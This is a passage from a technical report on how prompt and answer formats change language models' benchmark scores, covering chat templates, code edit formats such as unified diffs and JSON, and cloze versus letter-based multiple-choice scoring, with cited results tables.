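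Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models on mathematics without a chat template, and report that comparing the untrained models with and without one supported this choice. The template harms some of these models more than others. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it lowered the MATH-500 score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 29 points but that of Qwen3-8B-Base by only 6. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used the Qwen-Math template to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, so a good deal of any gain over their templated starting scores could come from the models learning to handle the format.

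Removing the template may not bring out all of a base model's ability either. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, they chose a period with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This opening raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

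Wang and colleagues chose these openings without using correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampled answers to 30 training problems with each, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. Length alone does not explain the improvement, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long and scored below the model's normal result.

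Olmo's training data is public, so they could also test where the effect came from. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of that data. They replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model on it. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37% on MATH-500, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited version. Swapping a word adds no benchmark answers to the data, so leaked answers can't explain the difference between the two models. The experiment is also much stronger evidence than a correlation that a format works because of what came after it in training.

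## Chat templates on chat-tuned models

A chat-tuned model scores higher on some tasks when the prompt uses its chat template, and higher on others when the evaluator supplies plain text. The second result is unexpected, because developers train the model on conversations in that template. The difference in score also depends on how the evaluator fits the question and any solved examples into the template.

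### Following instructions and rating job applicants

Chat templates most clearly improve instruction following. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), a community article, tested seven open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. For example, a prompt may ask for 450 to 500 words or a reply in JSON. All seven models scored higher with their own templates. Zephyr-7b-beta gained 39 points, far more than the statistical uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points.

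The template also helped models judge job applicants. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations, at three levels of competence, and presented each one in several styles of résumé. The model scored every résumé separately. Their main measure, validity, covers pairs in which applicant i is stronger than applicant j:

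Validity = (1/N) Σ I[sᵢ > sⱼ]

Here N is the number of pairs, s is the model's score, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is the share of pairwise decisions that changed when the same facts appeared in another style.

| Measure and prompt | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, plain prompt | 0.287 | 0.321 | 0.622 |
| Validity, template | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
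| Flip rate, plain prompt | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.357 |
| Flip rate, template | 0.456 | 0.285 | 0.296 |

BM25, a simple keyword-matching method, reached a validity of 0.488. Someone who used only plain prompts would have concluded that the two smaller models were worse than keyword matching.

Ties may explain their very low validity scores. Random scores with no ties would give a validity of about 0.5, but a tie counts as a failure, so a model that gives most applicants the same score can fall far below that. The template may have helped partly by making the smaller models spread out their scores. It did not make every model more consistent, since Gemma's flip rate rose. Chen and Xiao treat their confidence intervals as pilot-scale evidence because the study covered only 17 occupations.

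### Finding a sentence in a long text

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect on a retrieval task. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. Recall was the share of the answer's keywords that appeared in the first 100 tokens of output. They ran 400 tests on each model, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the sentence.

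All eight chat-tuned models had lower recall with the template, by 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points. The smallest losses could be due to chance. The worst-affected model dropped from 99.3% to 84.7%, and to 72.0% when the researchers also stopped supplying the first words of its answer. Without the template, every chat-tuned model scored at least 96%, and three scored higher than their base models. Chat tuning had therefore left the models' ability to find the sentence largely intact.

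Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. When the template marked the long text as the user's, weight shifted from that text to the assistant's words. They suspect this bias comes from training conversations in which the model could answer from what it had already learned, with little need for the text the user supplied.

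To test this, they shifted attention back to the user's text in two Llama-2 chat models. They multiplied the weights on all other tokens by a number α between 0 and 1, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1:

Att′(x, y) = Att(x, y) / Z if y is a user token, and α · Att(x, y) / Z otherwise

Att(x, y) is the weight that token x gives to token y, and Z does the rescaling. Recall for Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. That recovers a little under half of the loss, which may be a slight overestimate because the researchers chose the best of six values of α on the same test. Scores on DROP, a set of reading questions that often need arithmetic, fell slightly. Some newer models also found every hidden sentence in texts of under 4,000 tokens even though their attention to the user's text had dropped. Attention therefore seems to explain only part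 of the loss.

The researchers' remedy changes the training data. For each reply in a training conversation, they calculated how much attention it paid to the user's messages:

s(Y) = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_h Σ_{x∈X} Att_h(y, x)

Y is the reply, X contains all the user's tokens so far, and h ranges over the attention heads, which each compute their own weights in parallel. If s was above 0.6, a special marker was added to the user's message. Once the model has been trained on these conversations, a user can add the marker to any question about a supplied text.

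For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the marker raised recall from 33.8% to 70.1%. On SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a short passage, the marker improved the scores of all nine combinations of model and training set, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. But the ShareGPT model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. An evaluator can't apply this remedy to a finished model, but can test the model without its template or supply the first words of the answer.

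### Short answers to mathematics problems

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) compared prompts before studying the skipping and repeating of a model's layers. All six of their models were chat-tuned. The prompt asked for only a final answer in a LaTeX box and gave one solved example, "What is 1+1?". The software stopped each reply after 50 tokens.

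On a sample of 200 questions, adding the template lowered the score of every model. In this comparison, the solved example was inside the user's message, next to the real question. On the full set of 10,000 questions, the researchers also tried a template prompt in which the example was an earlier exchange: the user asks for 1+1 and the assistant replies with a boxed 2. The scores are percentages:

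| Model | No template (200) | Template, example in the same message (200) | No template (10,000) | Template, example as earlier turns (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

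The last column also used different wording and a different grading program, so its differences from the column before it don't come from format alone. Even so, they make it hard to conclude that templates hurt performance in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18 points in the small test and almost nothing in the large one. Qwen3-32B went from near zero to its best score. Without the template, 38.6% of Qwen3-32B's replies contained no boxed answer, largely because the model started to reason and ran out of tokens. When the example was given as earlier turns, 0.2% of replies lacked a boxed answer.

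A single example can matter more than the template. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on 1,651 problems from the MATH collection. With no example, the template cut the model's overall score from about 21.5% to 1.6%. With the 1+1 example, it cut the score only from about 35.2% to 34.0%, even though the example was in the same message as the question. An example that simple can't have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have helped with the form of the answer.

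### Gemma 3 on two sets of tasks

Results for Google's Gemma 3 12B show how an average can hide large effects. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested the chat-tuned version, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with the model's own template and with the Alpaca layout. Alpaca is plain text with headings for the instruction and the response, so it resembles a document more than a conversation.

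On TRACE-8, eight varied tasks that include code completion, arithmetic and summaries, Gemma averaged 0.31 with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with its own. Alpaca did at least as well on every task. On CITB-19, a set of 19 dialogue tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35. But Gemma's own template lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.8 on some tasks that required writing a reply, and raised it by about as much on tasks that required choosing or classifying.

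The TRACE-8 scores probably reflect the form of the answers as much as their content. Even with Alpaca, Gemma got only 5% and 7% on the two arithmetic tasks, which is implausibly low for a 12-billion-parameter model if the scorer accepted every correct answer. The template could have lowered such scores just by making replies more conversational.

### How a test harness applies a template

A test harness is a program that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the output. One widely used harness is lm-evaluation-harness, the lm-eval package. Its documentation describes a setting that applies the model's own template, after which the harness builds each prompt roughly as follows:

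1. It writes the question in the task's usual layout, such as "Question: What color is the sky?" followed by "Answer:" on a new line.
2. It puts this text after a marker for the user's turn. If the evaluator has supplied a system message, that goes at the start of the conversation.
3. It turns solved examples into earlier exchanges, with each question as a user's message and each answer as the assistant's. Another setting turns this off.
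4. It adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The evaluator can also supply the first words of the reply.
5. It places the answer directly after that marker when it needs the answer's probability. Without a template, the harness would put a space between "Answer:" and "blue". With one, it drops this space, called the delimiter, because the template handles the spacing.

Adding a chat template to a document-style prompt often mixes the two framings. The word "Answer:" stays at the end of the user's message, where few real users would write it. A score labelled "with template" may therefore come from a document prompt wrapped in chat markers, and a natural request could give a different score.

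A mistake at any of these steps can look like a weak model:

| Step | Mistake | Likely sign in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Role markers | Markers from another model | Rambling replies and poor instruction following |
| System message | Present for some models and missing for others | Differences in tone or length that look like differences in ability |
| Solved examples | All in one message, for a model that needs separate turns | Explanations where the examples showed bare answers |
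| Start of the assistant's turn | Missing marker | Output that continues the user's message |
| First words of the reply | Missing, when the scorer expects a set form | Sensible replies that the scorer rejects |
| Delimiter | Extra space before the answer | Multiple-choice scores closer to guessing, with no faulty text to see |

Most of these signs are inferred from how the templates work, but Westerhoff and colleagues' results show how large one of them can be. When Qwen3-8B received a templated question with no example, 91.2% of its replies had no boxed answer, and it scored 5.1%. Supplying the start of the reply put a boxed answer in every reply and raised the score to 31.6%.

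A mistake in the delimiter is the hardest to notice, because the harness compares probabilities and the model writes no text for an evaluator to read. The supplied first words can cause the same kind of trouble. The documentation's example, "The answer is: ", ends in a space, so it is worth checking how the tokenizer splits the text there.

Some online services accept only a list of messages and apply the template themselves. The harness can't run tasks scored by probability through these services. An evaluator who switches to one has to collect written answers instead, which changes the scoring method as well as the prompt format.

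### Models tied to one format

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models appear to depend on their chat format more than most models do. OpenAI trained them on a format called harmony, which structures the conversation, the model's reasoning and its calls to outside tools, and lets the model write to separate channels. In its developer instructions, OpenAI says gpt-oss should not be used without harmony because "it will not work correctly". According to the model card, *gpt oss*, the tokenizer has special tokens just for this format.

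The developer strongly warns against using gpt-oss without harmony, but the warning doesn't include scores with and without it. We therefore can't tell from it whether a plain prompt would lower the model's score by five points or remove nearly all its ability, or whether the loss would be equal across tasks. Evaluators should use harmony for the main result, but a plain-text run would still be informative.

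The software also has to parse the model's harmony output correctly. In a forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that worked well on questions needing a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed five or more, the model's output sometimes contained a tool call as raw harmony text. The agent software treated this as the final answer and stopped. In a benchmark, the same fault would look like an inability to do long tasks. This is one user's report, and it is unclear from the post whether the model or the software was at fault.

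### Task type and the amount of chat tuning

The type of task is a poor guide to whether a given model needs its template. The template tends to help when the model has to carry out an instruction, and to hurt when the answer is a short string in a fixed form or a sentence from the prompt. But the template helped with rating résumés, which also calls for a short answer. On CITB-19, Gemma's template helped with choosing and classifying and hurt with writing replies, the reverse of the usual pattern.

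The evidence is also thin for each type of task. The instruction-following result comes from one benchmark and models released by early 2024. The retrieval result covers eight models, none above 27 billion parameters. The mathematics results come from answers of at most 50 tokens, which is a poor test of models that normally reason at length.

There is even less evidence about how the amount of chat tuning affects a model's dependence on its template. More chat tuning could plausibly increase that dependence, and OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss fits that idea. But Qwen3-8B, which has also had extensive chat tuning, scored about the same with and without its template on Westerhoff and colleagues' 200 questions. Some Qwen base models, which have had no chat tuning, also lost accuracy in mathematics with the template.

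Wang and colleagues' training runs suggest that the content of the conversations matters as well as their number. With the template and without the special marker, Llama-2-7B had a recall of 33.8% after training on about 94,000 ShareGPT conversations and 98.5% after training on about 208,000 from the synthetic UltraChat collection. More training did not mean worse retrieval here, although the two collections differ in much besides size. The researchers did not report these models' recall without the template, so the change in the format gap can't be calculated from these runs.

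A better experiment would be to save copies of one model at several points during chat tuning and test each copy with and without the template. Developers of closed models could do this easily. Outsiders usually can't test those models without the template at all, because the service applies it before the prompt reaches the model.

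## Code: files, function stubs, edits and JSON

Source code is another large part of pretraining text with a fixed layout. As with chess, an evaluator can pose a programming task as a document or as a message. The evaluator must also choose how the model should return its answer, which hardly mattered for chess.

Take a function that puts a word in double quotes. An evaluator can supply a stub, which consists of the function's name and inputs and a docstring (a description in quotation marks), and let the model write the rest:

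```python
def quote(word):
    """Return the word inside double quotes."""
```

The task might be written as a chat message: "Write a Python function called quote that returns a word inside double quotes." The reply may then mix code with explanation.

If the function already exists but has a mistake in it, the model can return an edit. This one is a unified diff, the format in which the version-control program Git shows changes:

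```
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 def quote(word):
     """Return the word inside double quotes."""
-    return word
+    return '"' + word + '"'
```

Software that calls a model often wants the answer in JSON, a format for passing data between programs:

```
{"path": "text.py", "content": "def quote(word):\n    return '\"' + word + '\"'\n"}
```

A function stub and a chat message present the task to the model differently. Requiring the answer as a diff or a JSON object changes what the model has to write, which affects measured capability at least as much.

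### BigCodeBench as stubs and as requests

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call on many different software libraries. Its Complete version gives the model a stub with a docstring, and its Instruct version puts the same task as a plain request. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, used both versions to follow a model through chat tuning. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on growing shares of a set of 75,000 coding instructions, and then on growing shares of a second set of 110,000. The model received the Complete tasks as code to continue and the Instruct tasks through a chat template. Here are six of the twelve trained versions, with the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt:

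| Training so far | Complete | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | – | – |
| 5% of the first set | 38.0 | 36.1 | +1.9 |
| 20% of the first set | 37.9 | 33.2 | +4.7 |
| 60% of the first set | 33.2 | 35.1 | −1.9 |
| All of the first set | 38.2 | 35.1 | +3.1 |
| First set and 40% of the second | 31.4 | 35.3 | −3.9 |
| Both sets | 27.9 | 33.3 | −5.4 |

Averaged over all twelve versions, the scores are almost the same, at 34.6 for Complete and 34.9 for Instruct. But Complete was ahead by an average of 1.7 points in the first set, and Instruct was ahead by an average of 3.0 in the second. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

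The drop of almost 12 points in the model's Complete score probably overstates how much programming ability it lost in training. Its Instruct score fell by less than 3 points between the lightest and the heaviest training. It scored 81.7% at both levels on HumanEval, an older set of programming problems that Chang and colleagues posed as instructions. The training seems mostly to have made the model worse at continuing a stub.

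Chat tuning doesn't have to lower scores on Complete. Alibaba's own chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder beat their base models on it at all four sizes, by 3 to 7 points, so the choice of training data presumably matters.

Framing may not be the only cause of a score difference between the two versions of BigCodeBench, Complete and Instruct. The docstring in Complete can specify input types, the errors to raise and sample results. If the plain request in Instruct leaves any of this out, the missing detail could explain a higher score on Complete, but not the 5-point lead for Instruct after training on both sets. An evaluator could isolate framing by pasting the whole docstring into the chat message.

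### Filling a gap in a file

Programmers also want a model to fill gaps in the middle of a file. Model developers train for this during pretraining by cutting a piece out of a file and using special tokens to mark the text before the gap, the text after it and the place for the answer. Code models therefore learn the infilling format in pretraining, although people never write files that way.

Chang and colleagues gave base and chat-tuned models the same infilling prompts. On SAFIM, a set of 17,720 gaps in code from four programming languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 69.7% before chat tuning and 57.4% after. DeepSeek-Coder-33B fell from 64.3% to 11.0%, but it lost less than half a point on a test of filling in single lines.

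The large drop probably has a lot to do with the model writing more code after it has filled the gap. Two of the researchers read 50 failed SAFIM answers from each version of a smaller DeepSeek model. Unnecessary extra code accounted for 10% of the base model's failures and 58% of the chat-tuned model's. Because a gap has code on both sides, adding more code after a correct answer can break the file.

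*Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) found that writing instructions as a comment beside the gap was ineffective and often made infilling worse. Comments in real files mostly describe the code around them, which may be why models make poor use of comments that give instructions. Docstrings more usually state what a function should do, and Chang and colleagues' chat-tuned models generally did better than the base models when a docstring described the missing code.

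### Other tasks written as code

Code might also help with tasks that involve no programming, if its layout is familiar to the model. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022), Madaan and colleagues had models generate structured everyday knowledge, such as the ordered steps of a plan. They converted the structures into Python, which has standard ways to write nested and linked items that ordinary prose lacks. A model trained on code could then produce the structures in a form similar to its training data, and they concluded that this was a simple and effective way to use such models.

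Evidence from later models is less clear. Meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance in mathematics more than a suggestion to use Python did, so a gain from a code-like prompt is weak evidence that the code layout caused the gain. A proper test would give one model the same task written as code, written as prose, and with an irrelevant change of similar length.

### Code inside JSON

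A JSON string begins and ends with a double quote and can't contain a literal line break. Each double quote in the code therefore needs a backslash before it, and each line break becomes `\n`. Each backslash already in the code must also be doubled. The body of the function above contains two double quotes that need escaping. Code that already contains backslashes is harder, because the model has to follow Python's escaping rules and JSON's at once. If it misses a backslash, the JSON may not parse, or it may parse into Python that doesn't run.

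Aider is a coding tool that works with models from many developers. Its *GPT code editing benchmarks* compared ways of returning code for 133 Python exercises, using the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of 2023. Writing out the whole updated file as ordinary text was the most reliable. OpenAI's function-calling interface, which wraps the code in JSON, did worse with every model. GPT-3.5 often invented a function called "python" and put an entire file where its arguments should go.

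A year later the effect was smaller but had not gone away. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports Aider's pass rates for four models, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Plain text with Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 0724 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.8% | 57.6% |

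The August version of GPT-4o also had a strict mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON of the requested shape. The model scored 56.9% in this mode, so invalid JSON can't explain why it did worse than with plain text. Either the Python inside the JSON was badly escaped, or the model wrote worse programs. Aider believes that complicated formats make models write worse code, but the pass rates alone can't confirm that. One check would be to count the recovered programs that fail to parse as Python.

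These are old models, and newer ones may well escape code without trouble, but developers still have reason to avoid escaping it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced tools that GPT-5 can call with plain text instead of JSON.

### Diffs and line numbers

Writing out a whole file to change one line is slow and expensive, so coding tools often prompt the model for an edit instead. In a search-and-replace edit, the model copies the old lines and then writes the new ones. A unified diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

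Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* compared search-and-replace edits with unified diffs on 89 tasks. In each task, the model had to move a method out of its class in a large file. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) scored 20% with search-and-replace and 61% with unified diffs. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) went from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too long for its context window.

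Aider's title refers to the model's habit of leaving comments like "add logic here" in place of code. With unified diffs, GPT-4 Turbo did this on 4 tasks instead of 12. But the number of tasks it passed rose from about 18 to about 54, so most of the gain must have another cause. Aider also suggests that the model is familiar with the format from Git, and that a diff may encourage rigor because it reads like input for a program.

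Aider's version of the unified diff format leaves out the line numbers. In the diff of `quote`, the header `@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@` means that the change covers three lines starting at line 1, both before and after the edit. A model writes this header before the lines it describes, so it has to count through the file to find the starting line and predict how many lines it will write, and it can't correct the header afterwards.

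Training doesn't solve this. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model separately on each of several output formats and averaged its scores on five editing tests:

| Output format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1 |
| Changed lines only, located by line number | 14.1 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 31.1 |
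| Standard unified diff | 33.2 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7 |
| Diff located by quoting at least three lines of context | 54.4 |
| Replacement of whole functions | 57.3 |

The model averaged 48.7 before any of this training and well below that after training on diffs with line numbers, so fine-tuning failed to make up for the format, as it did for GPT-3.5's move-by-move chess prompts. Familiarity can't explain the ranking either, because unified diffs are very common in public code, while Cheng and colleagues devised the whole-function format themselves. But the model writes ordinary code inside a whole-function edit, whereas a diff breaks code into fragments.

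Cheng and colleagues' software placed each edit by its line numbers alone, so one wrong number could ruin a correct change. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, ignored the numbers wherever the edit could be placed without them. They took 1,000 real changes from public repositories, showed the model the code before and after, and asked for the difference. The model had no programming problem to solve, so this is close to a pure test of expressing a known change. The table shows how often applying the model's edit reproduced the new code exactly:

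| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |

Line numbers did no harm here, and removing them made most of these models perform worse. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help a model keep its edits in file order, and that a diff without them is less familiar. The damage in Cheng and colleagues' experiment therefore came largely from software that relied on the numbers being correct.

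Search-and-replace was best for the larger models, the reverse of Aider's result with GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks, models and patching software all differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4.1-nano almost never succeeded with search-and-replace, so no single edit format would have been fair to every model in the table. Exact-match scores can also miss a lot of partly correct work. The lines GPT-4o added in its unified diffs scored 0.90 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones, but only 41% of the diffs worked exactly.

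### Edit formats learned in later training

A model may be able to use an edit format because its developer trained it on that format after pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on a format called V4A, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* describes in detail. V4A has no line numbers. It locates a change by the surrounding lines and, if those aren't unique, by the name of the class or function.

When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a unified diff without describing the format, it wrote more than half of its answers in V4A instead and scored 34%. Describing the format in the system message raised the score to 76%. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the instructions for a later tool, developers don't supply a description of the input, because the model can already build it.

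OpenAI's patch format is less familiar to other companies' models. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) tested how well 16 models could fix small bugs added to files from React, a widely used web library, using different edit tools. With an OpenAI-style patch tool, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with _can1357's new tool. This tool labels every line of the file with a short code, and the model gives the codes of the lines to change.

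The format is too new for any model to have trained on it. An unfamiliar format can evidently work well if it is easy to write, and this one doesn't require the model to copy old text exactly. Bias could hardly produce a tenfold difference, although the tool's inventor isn't a neutral judge of it.

Later training can also make a model less flexible. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) describes failed edits in Pi, an open-source coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements in JSON. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields, such as "requireUnique", and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this. In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly correct.

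Ronacher guesses that Anthropic trained the newer models in something like Claude Code, its own agent, which uses a simpler edit tool and silently discards unknown fields. A model would then be rewarded despite the extra field, so training wouldn't teach it to stop adding one. This explanation fits the facts, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's training. The fault never appeared with a fresh request, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time in one user's long session. Strict mode removed the problem in Ronacher's tests.

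*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models learn to write edits in later training. It trained coding agents to find the relevant function in a codebase and write a plan to fix it. In one version the agent wrote the plan into the file with a string-replacement edit, and in the other it put the plan in a message. Performance collapsed on SWE-bench, where a model fixes real problems reported on GitHub, when training left out the edits.

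Some coding agents now choose an edit format to suit the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports 13 edit formats in Aider. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool like OpenAI's own and removes the string-replacement tools. An evaluator who gives every model the same edit tool holds the format fixed but may favor models trained on that format.

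### Wrong programs and unusable edits

A test that only runs the final code counts a rejected edit as a failure, even if the change in it was correct. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, which covers 225 exercises, helps separate format errors from wrong code by reporting both the pass rate and the percentage of problems on which the model complied with the edit format. If a model scores 30% and only half of its edits apply, 60% of the usable edits pass the tests. That 60% is a rough estimate of the score the model would get without format errors. It could be too high if edits fail more often on long and difficult tasks, or too low if the format also made the code worse. Running the same tasks with whole-file answers is a better check, at least when the files are short.

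Some tools also repair faulty edits. Aider tries to work out what a faulty diff was meant to do, for example by restoring missing indentation. Turning this off produced nine times as many editing errors on its older set of exercises. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses a language model to fix edits that won't apply. The more a tool repairs, the more the score depends on the tool as well as the model, so a fair comparison needs the same repairs for every model.

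Agents that can try again often recover from a failed edit, so a poor edit format can raise their costs more than it lowers their scores. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes an edit tool that works on named parts of a program instead of exact strings. Replacing this tool with string replacement lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points but raised its cost by 38.7%. Under a tight limit on attempts or spending, the same format problem could have looked like a lack of programming ability.

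## How the answer is collected and scored

The way an evaluator collects a model's answers can change its score by tens of points. Evaluators can compare the probabilities of the possible answers, ask for the letter of an option, let the model write freely and search the text, or require a fixed structure such as JSON. A coding agent's correct edit can count as a failure because the software can't apply it, and correct answers on simpler tests can be marked wrong for similar reasons.

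### Cloze scoring and answer length

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation and picks the highest. For an answer a to a question q, the simplest score is

ln P(a | q)

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by length, measured in tokens or characters:

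ln P(a | q) / tokens(a)  or  ln P(a | q) / characters(a)

Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and the model gives two of the options these (invented) log-probabilities:

| | It is cold | It is less dense than liquid water |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 7 |
| Characters, with the leading space | 11 | 35 |
| Log-probability | −4.5 | −7.0 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.50 | −1.00 |
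| Log-probability per character | −0.41 | −0.20 |

Without normalization, the short wrong answer wins. With either kind of normalization, the right answer wins, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

Another correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare prompt u = "Answer:":

ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | u) ]

The bare-prompt correction helps when the right answer has unusual wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub". *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, compared the methods on 15 models and ten benchmarks and found that none was best on every benchmark. Dividing by the number of characters gave all 15 models their best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, while the bare-prompt correction did the same on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.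 On yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters slightly helped some models, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". *OLMES* fixed one method for each benchmark, which lowered scores by about a point at most compared with choosing the best method for each model.

### Option letters

When the prompt lists the options and asks for a letter, the model can compare them, and "none of the above" makes sense as an answer. But the model also has to connect its answer to a label, which it may not have learned to do. Gu and colleagues tracked how a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, during pretraining. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, though cloze scoring already showed some knowledge. After that, the letter score kept rising while the cloze score levelled off.

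Finished models differ in the same way. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the 15 models scored near chance with letters and above it with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Results from the two methods were often published under one name. Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze scoring, put Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B almost level at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta's figures, which used letters, were 67.6% and 78.6%.

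Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and keeping the better score for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows this rule.

The better method also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models without solved examples and averaged their scores:

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
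| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the natural continuation of a text, and pretraining teaches models to continue text. In Gu and colleagues' tests, which included five solved examples, the strongest models did about as well when they answered by letter as when they were scored on the text of each ending. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from models not picking up the task of answering by letter.

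Intuition is a poor guide to which method suits a given question. When Lee, Jung and colleagues chose the method for each question by hand-written linguistic rules, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell an average of 17 points below what each model's better method gave. A classifier trained on the models' own results produced gains of up to 28 points on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, but these gains are weak evidence of hidden ability because the classifier's input included the index of the correct answer. If a weak model nearly always writes "A", the classifier can choose the letter format when the correct answer is A, and the model gets the point without solving the question.

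### One question in four forms

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, sentences with a blank, and open questions. Each form had three wordings, and a model solved a form if it got at least two of them right. They then trained GLM4-9B, an open model, on different mixtures. The two middle columns used equal amounts of training data:

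| Share of questions solved | No extra training | Multiple choice only | All four forms for 30% of questions | All four forms for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| Blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| At least one form | 76.7% | 81.6% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
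| All four forms | 12.1% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 19.6% |

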